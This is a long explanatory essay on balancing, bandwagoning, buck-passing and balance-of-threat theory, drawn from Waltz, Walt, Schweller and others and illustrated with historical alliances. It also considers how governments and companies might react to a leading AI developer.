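# Balancing and bandwagoning: how states and firms react to a rising power, and to a frontier AI leader

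## The choice between opposing a rising power and joining it

In the study of international relations, *balancing* means acting to check a stronger or more threatening state, and *bandwagoning* means joining the stronger side. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to balance against power. Stephen Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, argued that they balance against threats, and Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, answered that many states join the winner for what they can get. All three wrote about armies and alliances, but the same choice now arises in artificial intelligence, where a single country or company could get far ahead of everyone else.

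Athens faced this choice in the late 350s BC. Sparta had lost its dominance of the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, and was trying to win it back, starting with Megalopolis in Arcadia. Both cities sent envoys to Athens. The Athenians had little reason to like Megalopolis, which was an ally of their other great rival, Thebes. Athens had also fought alongside Sparta against the Arcadians at the battle of Mantinea in 362 BC. Sparta now offered to back Athens' claim to Oropus, a border town that Thebes was holding.

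Athens could build up its own forces and wait, ally with Megalopolis, leave Thebes to rescue Megalopolis, or go along with Sparta and gain Oropus.

Demosthenes, in *For the People of Megalopolis* (1930 translation; also titled *For the Megalopolitans*), urged the Assembly to side with the Arcadians. He said Athens was safest when neither Sparta nor Thebes was strong enough to harm it. If Megalopolis fell, he argued, Messene would be next, and Athens had sworn to defend Messene, so it would end up opposing Sparta anyway, but later and with less honour. He thought it better to give up Oropus than to sacrifice the whole Peloponnese for it. If Thebes lost its own war, he added, a surviving Arcadia would still balance Sparta from across the border. Davide Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) dates the debate over balancing and bandwagoning to this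 speech and notes that many scholars consider it the first explicit formulation of balance-of-power theory.

### Names for the options

Megalopolis sent envoys to Athens because it had no court or police force to turn to. Scholars call this condition *anarchy*, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. The word does not imply chaos. Greek cities kept many of their treaties, but only other cities could punish a city for breaking one.

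A *great power* is one of the few states that all the others must take into account in a major war, as Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary were in 1914. A *hegemon* is so strong that no rival or likely coalition can match it. Napoleon tried to make France one, and the usual modern example is the United States in the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The difference matters here because, Fiammenghi argues, once no group of states can defeat the strongest one, their only option is to bandwagon with it.

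*Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) distinguishes two forms of balancing. *Internal balancing* means arming and copying rivals' military advances, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Second World War. *External balancing* means finding allies, as France and Russia did in the early 1890s when they allied against Germany. Walt recounts that German leaders had believed such an alliance impossible.

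*Buck-passing* means leaving others the burden of checking a dangerous state. Athens would have passed the buck if it had left the Thebans to defend Megalopolis. In *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder contrast it with the opposite error, in which a state chains itself to a reckless ally and follows it into war.

*Hedging* means keeping ties with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. Singapore, for example, lets the American navy use its bases but trades more with China than with any other country.

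Real cases can be hard to classify. When Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939, he may have been joining the stronger side to divert an attack from the Soviet Union, or he may have been leaving Britain and France to do the fighting. Schweller doubts that the two differ. Some scholars think the two-way choice is too crude. Fiammenghi lists seven further options from their work, including hiding, distancing and binding, besides buck-passing and hedging.

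The last two terms describe what a state wants. A *status-quo state* mainly wants to keep what it has, and a *revisionist state* mainly wants to gain what it lacks. In the 1930s, Britain had an empire to keep, while Mussolini's Italy wanted to dominate the Mediterranean. Germany's growing power threatened Britain's position but gave Mussolini an opportunity, so the same rise could push the two governments in opposite directions.

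### Two meanings of "bandwagoning"

In ordinary English, people climb aboard a bandwagon when they back the side that looks likely to win, either gladly or because they see no point in holding out. Waltz, who credited the term to his colleague Stephen Van Evera, stayed close to this usage in 1979. In his account, a state bandwagons when it joins the stronger coalition and balances when it joins the weaker one. Walt then redefined both terms, saying that a state balances when it allies with others against the prevailing threat and bandwagons when it aligns with the source of that threat.

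The two definitions agree on some cases. When Napoleon coerced Holland into supporting the French Empire, Holland both joined the stronger side and gave in to the state that endangered it. The definitions differ when a state joins the stronger side without being coerced. During the War of the Spanish Succession, the Italians promptly went over to Austria after Austrian troops beat the French at Chiari in northern Italy. According to Schweller, they cared for neither dynasty and only wanted to be on the winning side. They joined the stronger side without yielding to any particular threat, because the danger they faced was being on the losing side, whichever dynasty won.

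Italy's declaration of war on France in 1940 is a more awkward case, because Germany was winning and Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils. Walt had earlier given this as an example of bandwagoning, so he knew about the motive. Schweller objects to how Walt tests his theory. Walt looks at states that face a significant external threat and treats both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to that threat, so he leaves out states that join the winner out of greed without being threatened. Schweller says this biases the test towards finding balancing.

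Schweller has a point that Walt's definition affects how often bandwagoning is counted, but that does not make the definition a mistake. It suits a study of how threatened states behave, and Schweller concedes that Walt has a good theory of that. The problem arises when other writers repeat a result about threatened states as if it applied to all states. Two historians could study the same century of alliances and agree on every event, yet report very different frequencies of bandwagoning because one counted only surrenders to a threat and the other counted every move to the stronger side.

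In this report, "bandwagoning" means joining the stronger side for any reason, and "yielding to the threat" refers to Walt's narrower sense of the term. However, the wider sense overlaps with balancing. When Turkey declared war on Germany in February 1945, the Allies had nearly won, so Turkey was joining the stronger side as well as a coalition against the more threatening state. Telling whether such a country acted out of fear or for advantage requires evidence of what its government wanted, and governments do not always leave a clear record of that.

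### Why the answer matters for policy

If states usually balance, each conquest creates new enemies for the conqueror, and expansion becomes self-defeating. A great power can then limit its commitments to the places it needs, because an aggressor's neighbours will resist for their own reasons. Intervening may even do harm, since local states may unite against the great power instead.

If states usually bandwagon, however, every success attracts followers, small losses lead to others, and a great power has reason to sacrifice lives and money for remote places with no value in themselves. Schweller uses terms from systems theory, describing balancing as negative feedback, which pushes a disturbed system back towards equilibrium, and bandwagoning as positive feedback, which amplifies the disturbance.

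Most scholars have believed that states tend to balance against a rising power, while policymakers have mostly feared that states will bandwagon with it. In 1635, for example, the count-duke of Olivares, Spain's chief minister, was expecting war with France and predicted that losing Milan, Flanders or Germany would lead to the loss of the rest of the Spanish monarchy: Italy and Flanders would follow Germany, the Indies would follow Flanders, and Naples and Sicily would follow Milan.

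Three centuries later the United States had to decide whether to take over from Britain in supporting Greece and Turkey. Schweller quotes Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, telling the cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe would be affected. The Truman Library's notes of the 7 March meeting, *Cabinet Meeting, March 7, 1947*, don't contain that sentence, but they record the same idea. In them Acheson calls Greece the key to the encirclement of France, Italy, Hungary and Turkey, and expects collapse in the Middle East and the Mediterranean if America stays out. He extended this argument to Iran and as far east as India when he briefed a group of congressmen. *Milestone Documents*, from the US National Archives, treats that briefing as the origin of what became known as the "domino theory". On 12 March President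 Truman asked Congress for $400 million to support the two countries.

An exchange in the cabinet notes shows how selectively people can apply the idea that losses spread from one country to the next. Julius Krug, the interior secretary, agreed that the United States had to go into Greece, but said its withdrawal from China conflicted with this approach. Acheson replied that the fundamentals were the same and the "incidences" different. Truman said that Chiang Kai-shek would not fight, and that helping him would be pouring sand down a rat hole. If losses do spread, it is hard to see why they would spread from Greece and not from China. Truman's answer was about whether aid would work, which is a separate question from whether losses spread.

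Another problem with reading Olivares and Acheson as believers in bandwagoning is that a government can expect one loss to lead to others and still expect its neighbours to resist. A conqueror who takes Milan gains a base from which to attack Naples, and Naples may then fall despite resisting. Or Naples may see what happened to Milan and change sides. Only the second case is bandwagoning, a distinction Walt himself drew in a later essay that Schweller quotes. The losses Olivares feared could spread in either way. So could those feared by Demosthenes, who thought Sparta would march from Megalopolis to Messene and wanted Athens to balance for that very reason.

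Would-be conquerors have also had to judge whether other states would oppose them or join them. Napoleon said in 1797 that once France had destroyed England, Europe would be at its feet. Lazare Carnot, who had organised the armies of the French Revolution, had reached the opposite conclusion after the victories of 1794. He wrote that France could perhaps take all the territory of ancient Gaul, but would only weaken itself and prepare an "interminable war".

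During the Cold War the two beliefs implied opposite budgets. Washington had to spend more on NATO if its European allies were inclined to drift towards Moscow whenever America looked weak, but it could spend less and let them do more if they were inclined to resist. Walt reports that American officials consistently expected the allies to drift. A National Security Council paper of 1953 warned that allies who doubted American will would be tempted by neutrality, and Dean Rusk, secretary of state in the 1960s, defended the war in Vietnam on similar grounds. Today Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, holds that America's pursuit of primacy discourages allies from paying for their own defence and unites its adversaries. In other words, it expects the allies to pass the buck and the adversaries to balance.

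Governments that misjudge how other states will react can suffer badly. France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join the French side, but Austria-Hungary stayed neutral. Japan's leaders expected their alliance with Germany and Italy to deter the United States from opposing them in the Far East, but Walt thinks it made the Americans resist harder.

### When the rising power is an AI developer

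A *frontier AI leader* is the state or company with the most capable AI systems. It can be either because companies build the leading systems and decide who may use them, but governments set the legal limits on those decisions. Governments also control the export of advanced chips and the land and power that data centres need, and they can buy or restrict what a company has made. One lead may therefore cause two sets of reactions, one among governments that face the leading country and another among companies that face the leading developer.

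The theories fit governments better than companies. Governments still live in anarchy, so if one of them breaks an agreement on AI, no court can compel it to comply. A company has a government above it. It can sue a rival, complain to a competition authority or ask the legislature for rules, and it need not fear that the leader will invade. It may well fear bankruptcy, but the owners of a failing company can sell it and keep the money, while the rulers of a conquered country rarely have that option. Evidence about states is therefore only indirect evidence about companies.

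Evidence on this choice is at least plentiful outside AI. It includes formal models of coalitions, laboratory games played for real stakes, about five centuries of diplomatic history and statistics drawn from it, and the decades of American primacy since 1991. For AI, the record is short, and different actions count as balancing or bandwagoning. A government that balances internally would fund its own models and chips, and one that balances externally would pool money, computing power or talent with others. One that bandwagons would take the leader's systems on the leader's terms. A company balances internally by spending on a rival model and externally by combining with other rivals. It bandwagons by building its products on the leader's model or selling itself to the leader.

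Contracts and budgets of this kind are hard to interpret, though they are easy to find. A company may rent the best model simply because it is the best, with no thought of taking sides. It is also unclear how to judge the overall outcome when actors react differently. Fiammenghi describes a case in which one state balances against a rising power and three others do nothing. Many scholars would say that balancing did not occur, since most states did not take part. Others would say that it worked, provided the one state made enough effort to restore a rough balance. Similarly, a single determined AI rival that caught up would check the leader, even if everyone else had become the leader's customer.

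## Waltz's argument that states balance against power

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz tries to explain why balances of power keep forming, whether or not anyone intends them to. He assumes that states have no authority above them and that they want at least to survive, and he derives the rest of his theory from these assumptions in chapters 5 and 6. Scholars call his approach *neorealism* to distinguish it from the older realism of Hans Morgenthau, who thought that statesmen always strive for more power.

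### From survival to the weaker side

A state with no protector has to look after itself. It may want wealth, territory or converts to its religion, but it can't pursue any of them once it has ceased to exist, so Waltz puts survival first. He called this a radical simplification and allowed that some states care more about other things, such as merging with a neighbour. (Schweller thinks it gives the theory a "status-quo bias".)

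If survival comes first, power is only a means to it. A weak state may invite an attack that more strength would have prevented, while a very strong one may frighten others into arming and joining forces. Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* concludes that sensible statesmen want an appropriate amount of power, whereas Morgenthau had treated power as an end in itself. John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) takes this to mean that states try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, and care even more that nobody gains at their expense. Waltz thinks bandwagoning is unwise for the same reason, since a state that helps a dangerous partner conquer others and lets it keep most of the spoils ends up weaker relative to that partner.

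Suppose that three states, A, B and C, have 45, 35 and 20 units of strength. If C helps A defeat B, C is left alone with a neighbour more than twice its size, and larger still if A has annexed B. If C joins B, the two have 55 units against 45, and A has reason to leave both alone. Waltz concludes that secondary states, if free to choose, "flock to the weaker side", because the stronger side is the one that can harm them.

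He added that the weaker side appreciates its allies more. In the example, C can ask for more from B because B needs its help, whereas A can beat B alone. Waltz's later essay gives a real case of a dominant partner that had little need of its allies. In 1956 the United States opposed the British and French attack on Egypt at Suez and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do so safely because Britain and France depended on it for their security far more than it depended on them. Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary in 1914, because that would have left it alone in the middle of Europe.

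Waltz added the condition that the weaker coalition must be strong enough to deter an attack. If C had only 5 units, joining B would bring B's side up to 40 against A's 45, and C would have made an enemy of A without deterring it. With more states involved, each has to guess whether enough others will join, since none wants to be the only one that defied A. No coalition can meet the condition against a hegemon, so Waltz's reason for joining the weaker side no longer applies in the very case where Fiammenghi expects states to bandwagon.

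### Markets and party conventions

Waltz relied on competition, rather than on governments' own reasoning, to explain why states balance. Mearsheimer stresses that Waltz rejected the assumption that states act rationally, and quotes him telling a conference in 2008 that he didn't like the word. Waltz took the idea of competition from economics. No firm wants low prices, but a firm that cuts its costs can undercut the rest, which must then copy it or go bankrupt. An economist can therefore predict that prices will fall towards costs without knowing anything about the people who run the firms.

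Waltz argues that competition among states works in a similar way. Governments that let rivals overtake them suffer for it, and others copy whatever succeeded. After Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, for example, the French brought in near-universal conscription. Over time most surviving states attend to their position in the balance, even if their leaders have no theory about it. Waltz describes this as the structure of the system selecting some kinds of behaviour over others. Structure here means the absence of a government above states and the number of great powers.

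The analogy with firms is weak in one respect, because bankruptcy removes bad firms fairly quickly, while states, as Waltz remarked, die far less often. Selection can't have weeded out many governments that balance badly, so the argument has to rely mostly on imitation. Imitation helps only if governments draw the right lesson from the few great wars they can study.

Waltz also described a competition in which rivals do join the leader. At an American party convention, candidates for the presidential nomination may combine for a while to stop the front-runner. But once one candidate looks likely to win, the others declare their support, because they all want the party to have a nominee, may hope for a post in the new administration, and aren't endangered by losing. Great powers, by contrast, don't want any of the others to win, because the winner could then do as it liked with its former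 partners as well as its former enemies.

The contrast implies that whether rivals balance depends on what they would lose if defeated. They should resist if defeat would leave them at the winner's mercy, but join the likely winner if they would stay safe and share in the gains.

Waltz used the contrast to distinguish politics inside a state from politics between states. Inside a state, party rules, elections and courts limit what a nominee can do to a defeated rival. But the risk of accepting another state's leadership also varies. Bavaria entered Bismarck's German Empire in 1871 and kept its own king, its postal service and the peacetime command of its army. It had much less to fear from Prussian leadership than France did. A government that expects terms like Bavaria's from a rising power is in much the same position as a losing candidate, so by Waltz's own reasoning it has grounds to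 join that power.

### Trying to balance and ending up in balance

Waltz predicts both that states try to balance and that balances result, but either could be true without the other. Austria and Russia tried to balance against Napoleon in 1805 and lost to him at Austerlitz. A balance could also arise among states that all want to dominate, if they keep blocking one another.

Waltz claimed to explain international outcomes. He left the decisions of particular governments to a separate theory of foreign policy, which he never supplied. So he was not troubled that Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all made bids for regional dominance that he would have considered foolish. All four bids failed, as he would have expected.

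Mearsheimer finds this defence unconvincing. He argues that the actions of the great powers largely determine the results, so a theory that cannot predict the actions is unlikely to predict the results reliably. Economists can answer that objection because one firm's bad decision makes little difference in a market with thousands of firms. But Europe had five or six great powers, and one government's mistake could decide a war. Waltz's defence is more persuasive over a century than over a decade, because other governments have time to react to a mistake. Waltz also made a claim about what states do, not only about results, when he wrote that balancing "is the behavior induced by the system".

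Waltz admitted that his predictions are indeterminate. He expected only a loosely defined balance that shifts over time, so it is hard to name a distribution of power that would prove him wrong. His predictions are equally loose about when states will balance. Germany and Austria-Hungary formed the Dual Alliance in 1879, but France and Russia, the obvious states to counter it, did not complete their own alliance until 1894.

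Historians can explain the fifteen-year gap by pointing to Bismarck, who worked to keep Russia tied to Germany. The last of his treaties with the Russians lapsed only in 1890, after he had left office. But this explanation depends on one chancellor's skill, which is outside Waltz's theory. Waltz saw the danger that whenever a balance failed to form, a defender of the theory could blame some domestic or diplomatic factor that the theory leaves out.

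Waltz suggested testing his theory on hard cases, in which states ally despite strong reasons not to. France and Russia again serve as his example, since a republic was allying with an autocracy. Such cases can support the theory, but looking for them will not reveal its failures. The theory would fail if a group of states that were free to choose, and could together have stopped a leader, either joined it or did nothing for so long that delay was no longer a believable excuse. That test requires deciding in advance how long is too long. Waltz never did, and he also gave no date when he forecast that other powers would balance against the United States after 1991.

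The end of anarchy would not refute Waltz's theory because, as he wrote after the Cold War, a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumes have changed. That is reasonable, but it means a critic has to show both that the conditions held and that states still failed to balance. The prediction about behaviour is the easier one to test, because a historian can at least count which states opposed a leader and which joined it.

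### Why each state would rather others did it

Balances may also form late because checking the leader protects every threatened state, including those that did nothing to help. Each state therefore prefers to leave the effort to others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

Suppose that three states would each lose 10 if a leader came to dominate them, and that any two could stop it by giving up 4 each. If two act, each ends up 6 better off than under domination, while the third, which gives up nothing, ends up 10 better off. A state that acts alone gives up 4 and fails to stop the leader. The outcome is stable if two states resist and the third does not, or if none resists and the leader wins. Which of these happens depends on what each government expects the others to do, so a shared interest in stopping the leader does not guarantee that anyone will.

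Christensen and Snyder point out that a government may also stand aside for a less innocent reason, because it expects to be stronger once the others have weakened each other by fighting. Waltz saw both motives in the 1930s. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. Some British and French leaders later hoped that Germany and Russia would hold each other in check, or fight to the finish.

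Waltz thought the problem belonged to *multipolar* systems, which have several great powers. In a *bipolar* system, which has two, neither can rely on another state to deal with the other. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain could describe the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among people the British knew nothing about. Waltz observes that President Truman could not say the same of the Koreans in 1950, because no other country was going to deal with the Soviet Union for him.

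An ambitious state can take advantage of this by moving in steps too small to unite its opponents. Hitler, for example, picked off isolated targets one at a time, hoping that a united opposition would not form. The German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had the same hope before the First World War.

Yet Waltz blamed the First World War on the opposite error, in which great powers chained themselves to reckless allies. Christensen and Snyder object that he has no way to predict which error states will make, and that an explanation that fits any policy and its opposite explains nothing. They think this does little damage to Waltz's argument that a world of several great powers is less stable than a world of two. But it is a serious problem for anyone who uses his theory to forecast what a particular government will do.

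Their remedy is to add one variable, which is whether governments believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attack looks easy, an ally may collapse within weeks, so its partners must commit beforehand and fight from the first day. If defence looks strong, waiting seems safe, because the ally can probably hold out alone and even an aggressor that wins will be exhausted.

French policy before 1914 fits the first pattern. Russia had given France only lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and the French decided to tighten the alliance whatever it took. In November 1912, Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army to restrain Serbia, and the Russians reacted cautiously. Raymond Poincaré, then France's prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also", and his war minister scolded the Russian military attaché for his government's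 weak response. In August 1914 Russia took a risk for France's benefit by rushing into East Prussia to draw German troops away from France. By 1939 Stalin was saying that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire.

Christensen and Snyder argue that both generations of leaders believed almost the reverse of the military facts. Leaders in 1914 remembered short, decisive wars and expected attacks to succeed, but defenders had the advantage. By the late 1930s, conditions had become much better for the attacker, but leaders remembered the trenches and trusted in defence. Governments' beliefs about the next war shaped their alliances, so an observer who knew only the number of great powers and the state of their weapons would have forecast the wrong behaviour both times.

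Christensen and Snyder consider several rival explanations. Ideology can't fully explain the buck-passing, since France had allied with the tsar. Poland's position between Germany and the Soviet Union can't fully explain it either, because Stalin continued to pass the buck after September 1939, when he and Hitler shared a border. They are less sure whether people in the 1930s avoided firm alliances because they thought such alliances had caused the last war. They found little evidence for this, but say that it was not a major focus of their research. This gap is serious because faith in defence and distrust of alliances both came out of the First World War, so a comparison of 1914 with 1939 can't easily separate their effects. They also built their explanation to fit these two cases, and claim only that the cases make it plausible.

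In a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) on the choice between balancing and buck-passing, Mearsheimer argues that threatened great powers usually prefer to pass the buck, because another state then bears the burden of fighting. The risk is that the other state fails to stop the aggressor. As an aggressor grows, fewer states can contain it alone. Once none can, buck-passing no longer makes sense and the threatened states have to combine. He also thinks that a state bordering the aggressor is more likely to balance than a distant one. He looks mainly at power and geography, whereas Christensen and Snyder look at what governments believe about war. In both accounts, the coalition may form too late.

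### What the theory predicts about a runaway leader

When one state pulls ahead, Waltz would expect its success to lead the others to build up their own strength or ally against it. "In international politics," he wrote, "success leads to failure." The leader's promises should do little to change this, since a stronger state can break them and no court will stop it.

The free-rider problem weakens this prediction while the lead is small, because each of the others can hope that somebody else will resist the leader. The proviso limits it once no coalition could match the leader, because joining the weaker side then no longer protects anyone. Resistance should be strongest between these points, but Waltz gives no reason to think that this period will be long enough for a coalition to form. France and Russia could take fifteen years to form theirs because Germany attacked neither of them in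 the meantime.

The theory implies that governments facing a country that leads in artificial intelligence should balance against it while they can still catch up. It implies much less about companies. A developer that falls behind is more like a losing candidate at a convention than a threatened state, because its owners can safely sell the company.

Waltz's argument also has the odd implication that two equally strong leading states should face equal opposition, even if one is an ocean away and wants nobody's territory while the other has massed an army on its neighbours' borders.

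## Walt's revision: states balance against threat

Walt kept most of Waltz's reasoning but thought governments react to the danger another state poses to them, not just to its power, which is only one source of that danger. He called this *balance-of-threat theory*.

### What makes a state threatening

In Walt's theory, threat has four components. *Aggregate power* is a state's total resources, including its population, industry and armed forces. *Proximity* matters because armies lose strength with distance and neighbours have borders to quarrel over. (Kautilya, an ancient Indian writer on statecraft, told conquerors to regard the king next door as an enemy and the king beyond him as a friend.) *Offensive capability* is the means to attack other states' territory, which a rich and populous state may lack. *Perceived aggressive intentions* are what other governments believe the state wants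 to do to them. Libya was a minor power in the 1980s, but France and the United States used force against it and many other governments imposed sanctions, because Muammar Gaddafi seemed intent on causing trouble.

Suppose two states each have 60 million people and the same industrial output and military budget. One lies across an ocean from a smaller country, spends its money on coastal defences and has left its neighbours alone for decades. The other borders the smaller country, spends its money on tanks and bombers, and claims one of that country's provinces. The two states are equal in population, output and military spending, but Walt would expect the smaller country to ally with the distant one against the near one.

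The Shah of Iran reasoned similarly during the Second World War. He told American officials that the United States was an especially valuable ally because it had "no contiguous frontiers and no selfish ends to serve in Iran", according to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, emphasized intentions. He wrote in his memoirs that Britain did not object in theory to one group of powers predominating in Europe if that made for stability and peace, and that it turned to the balance of power only when the predominant group became aggressive.

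Walt didn't assign numerical weights to the four components, and he thought nobody could tell beforehand which would matter most in a given case. The theory's prediction is therefore clear when all four point the same way, as in the example above, but much less clear when a country has to choose between a strong, distant state with hostile aims and a weaker neighbor.

### Coalitions larger than they needed to be

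The coalitions that beat Germany in the two world wars kept attracting members after they were strong enough to balance it. If states join the weaker side to restore a balance, this should not happen. Britain, France and Russia began the First World War with 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States joined, Germany's opponents had 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1.

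Walt argues that Germany was weaker than its enemies but more dangerous. Its conduct frightened states that had little else in common. Franklin Roosevelt told Joseph Davies, his former ambassador in Moscow, that he could not accept communism but would hold hands with the devil to get across this bridge. The same fear helps explain why the Allies stayed together until Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally, long after they could see they would win.

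Walt overstates how badly the figures for the world wars fit Waltz's theory. Factory output is a poor measure of an army's strength, and Germany had the most formidable army in Europe in 1914, so France and Russia could reasonably see themselves as the weaker side. The United States joined the first war after German submarines had sunk its ships, which fits Walt's theory well. But it joined the second because Japan attacked it and Germany then declared war, so it had little choice of allies.

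The Cold War is better evidence. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, and the Americans were far ahead in naval and air power. Western Europe nonetheless allied with the United States. By the late 1980s the American side had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet side and nearly twice its population. By Waltz's definition the west Europeans had been bandwagoning for forty years, since they had joined the stronger coalition and stayed in it. Walt's definition counts this as balancing, because the Soviet army in the middle of Europe was the greater threat, and west European leaders would have recognised that description more readily.

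### When a threatened state gives in

In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, Walt (1985) agreed with Waltz that joining the dominant power is risky, because it means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". But he expected some threatened states to yield anyway, and named three conditions that make this more likely.

A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition and may be the first to suffer for joining it. A state without available allies would have to resist alone. Once a war's outcome looks settled, a state gains nothing by staying with the losing side.

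Finland after the Second World War met the first two conditions. Urho Kekkonen, who became its president in 1956, argued that a Finland allied to a great power would have to stand guard on the Russian border, would be overrun first, and would have no say in decisions about war and peace. The Western powers had accepted Soviet predominance in Finland in 1947. Romania and Bulgaria met the third condition in 1944, when they changed sides as the Red Army reached them.

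Schweller records that Walt claimed only that a state may be somewhat more likely to yield when it is weak, when it has no allies or when the outcome is already settled. Some components of threat can therefore lead a state either to balance or to yield. If a powerful army is next door, a strong state will probably arm and look for allies, while a weak one may give in. During the Cold War most Central American governments stayed close to Washington, and Walt treats Cuba and Nicaragua, which turned to Moscow, as the exceptions. Aggressive intentions, by contrast, favor balancing, because a state has little reason to yield to an aggressor that no concession will satisfy.

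### The Middle East, 1955 to 1979

For *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt surveyed 36 alliances in the Middle East, involving 86 decisions by governments. He counted informal security cooperation as well as treaties, since much of the region's cooperation was never written into a treaty. He used the diplomatic record to judge whether each government had balanced against its main threat or yielded to it.

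Walt compared five explanations: that states balance, that they yield, that they ally with governments that share their ideology, that they follow whoever gives them aid, and that foreign agents and lobbies push them into alliances, which he called *penetration*. Balancing was far more common than yielding. Ideology, aid and penetration mattered less than threat, and he wrote that aid by itself had "relatively little impact on alliance choices".

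Ideology brought some governments together, but Arab nationalism also divided them. The movement called for one Arab nation, so governments could disagree over who should lead it, and a neighbour's claim to lead can endanger a ruler more than its army does. Egypt and Syria merged into a single state under Egypt's president, Nasser, in 1958, but Syria broke away three years later.

Lebovic (2004), in *Unity in Action*, thinks Walt exaggerated these quarrels. He studied events between governments rather than classifying alliances, using two large databases that cover 1948 to 1978 and 1966 to 1993. He looked for patterns of friendly and hostile conduct among Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian organisations. Into the 1970s, relations among Israel's main adversaries were more often cooperative than divided, and much of the cooperation grew out of the conflict with Israel.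 Lebovic concludes that Arab nationalism limited what Arab leaders could do.

Walt could answer that states facing Israel together were balancing against a threat, as he predicts. This is a fair answer for Egypt, Syria and Jordan, which bordered Israel and fought it. It explains less well why the cooperation faded when it did, unless the danger from Israel faded too. Lebovic takes the eventual breakdown of these alignments as further evidence that they rested on shared beliefs. Walt and Lebovic also measured different things, since two governments can denounce Israel together every week and still choose their allies in response to each other.

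A more serious limitation is that Walt studied the Middle East, a regional system inside a world divided between two superpowers. As Glenn Snyder's *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) notes, Walt himself recognised this, and recognised that the region's governments preferred superpower support to local allies. A threatened government could often turn to one superpower if the other was backing its enemy, so one of Walt's conditions for yielding, the lack of allies, was seldom present. The high rate of balancing he found may not hold in a world with only one superpower, or in places neither superpower cared about.

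### Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan

Walt's 1988 study tested whether the alliance policies of four countries from the 1940s to the 1980s were best explained by balancing against power, siding with the stronger state or balancing against threat. Three of the four were near the Soviet Union and all were much weaker than it, so if American officials were right to fear that nervous states would drift towards Moscow, these countries should have been likely to do so.

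Iran came closest to bandwagoning. After the Second World War the British and Americans withdrew their troops, but the Soviets stayed, and separatist republics appeared in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, offered Moscow an oil agreement, and in August 1946 he brought three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. He and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador, George Allen, what help they could expect, and got cautious answers. Acheson told Allen in early October that responsibility for Iran's independence rested mainly with Iran.

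On 17 October the Shah ordered Qavam to expel the Tudeh anyway. Washington did not announce a sale of military equipment until 28 October. The government later retook Azerbaijan. Qavam had made the oil agreement conditional on ratification by a parliament that he said could not be elected while Soviet troops remained. When the parliament met, it rejected the agreement.

Walt takes this sequence to show that Iran resisted without waiting for a firm American promise. Several historians he cites give Allen more credit, because he privately pressed Qavam on 11 October to act against the Tudeh and repeated his warnings to the Shah three days later. Even on their account, Iran acted on encouragement rather than a guarantee. The case is also awkward for Walt because Iran was weak, divided and unsure of its allies, which are conditions that he says make yielding more likely than usual.

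Turkey had an easier choice. In 1946 Moscow proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed Soviet bases there, and the Turks said they would resist even if they had to fight alone. They sought to join NATO, but Britain and France at first refused, arguing that Turkey was not European. Relations with Moscow later improved and the alliance with Washington loosened, especially after President Johnson's stern letter about Cyprus in 1964 and an American arms embargo in the 1970s. Walt expects an alliance to weaken like this when the threat that prompted it recedes. He notes that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 revived suspicions of Moscow.

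India and Pakistan worried mostly about each other. Pakistan joined American alliances meant to contain communism, but its president, Ayub Khan, later wrote that the main problem was Indian hostility and that "we had to look for allies to secure our position." Pakistan also drew close to communist China, India's other large neighbour, as Kautilya would have advised. India stayed non-aligned until it lost a border war to China in 1962. During the fighting it begged the United States to intervene. It then bought arms from both superpowers, receiving $92 million worth from the United States by 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union by May 1964. In 1971 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union.

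In these cases threat explains the choice of partner better than power or ideology does. Democratic India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, and Pakistan, a Muslim state, was friendly with both capitalist and communist states. But Walt devised the theory, chose the countries and judged the motives himself. He also came to treat balancing and yielding as ideal types that real behaviour only approximates, and wrote that balancing against a state "does not require unremitting hostility to it". This view fits Turkey in the 1970s, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a government that is friendly to both sides can count as balancing.

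### Slow democracies and insecure rulers

Schweller reviewed four sets of objections to Walt's theory and thought it withstood them all. One set came from Robert Kaufman, who argued that the 1930s should have been an easy case for the theory because Hitler had given ample warning of where he would take a powerful and dissatisfied Germany. Yet Britain and France appeased him. Kaufman blamed democratic politics, which he thought delays and weakens balancing. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when German troops occupied Prague.

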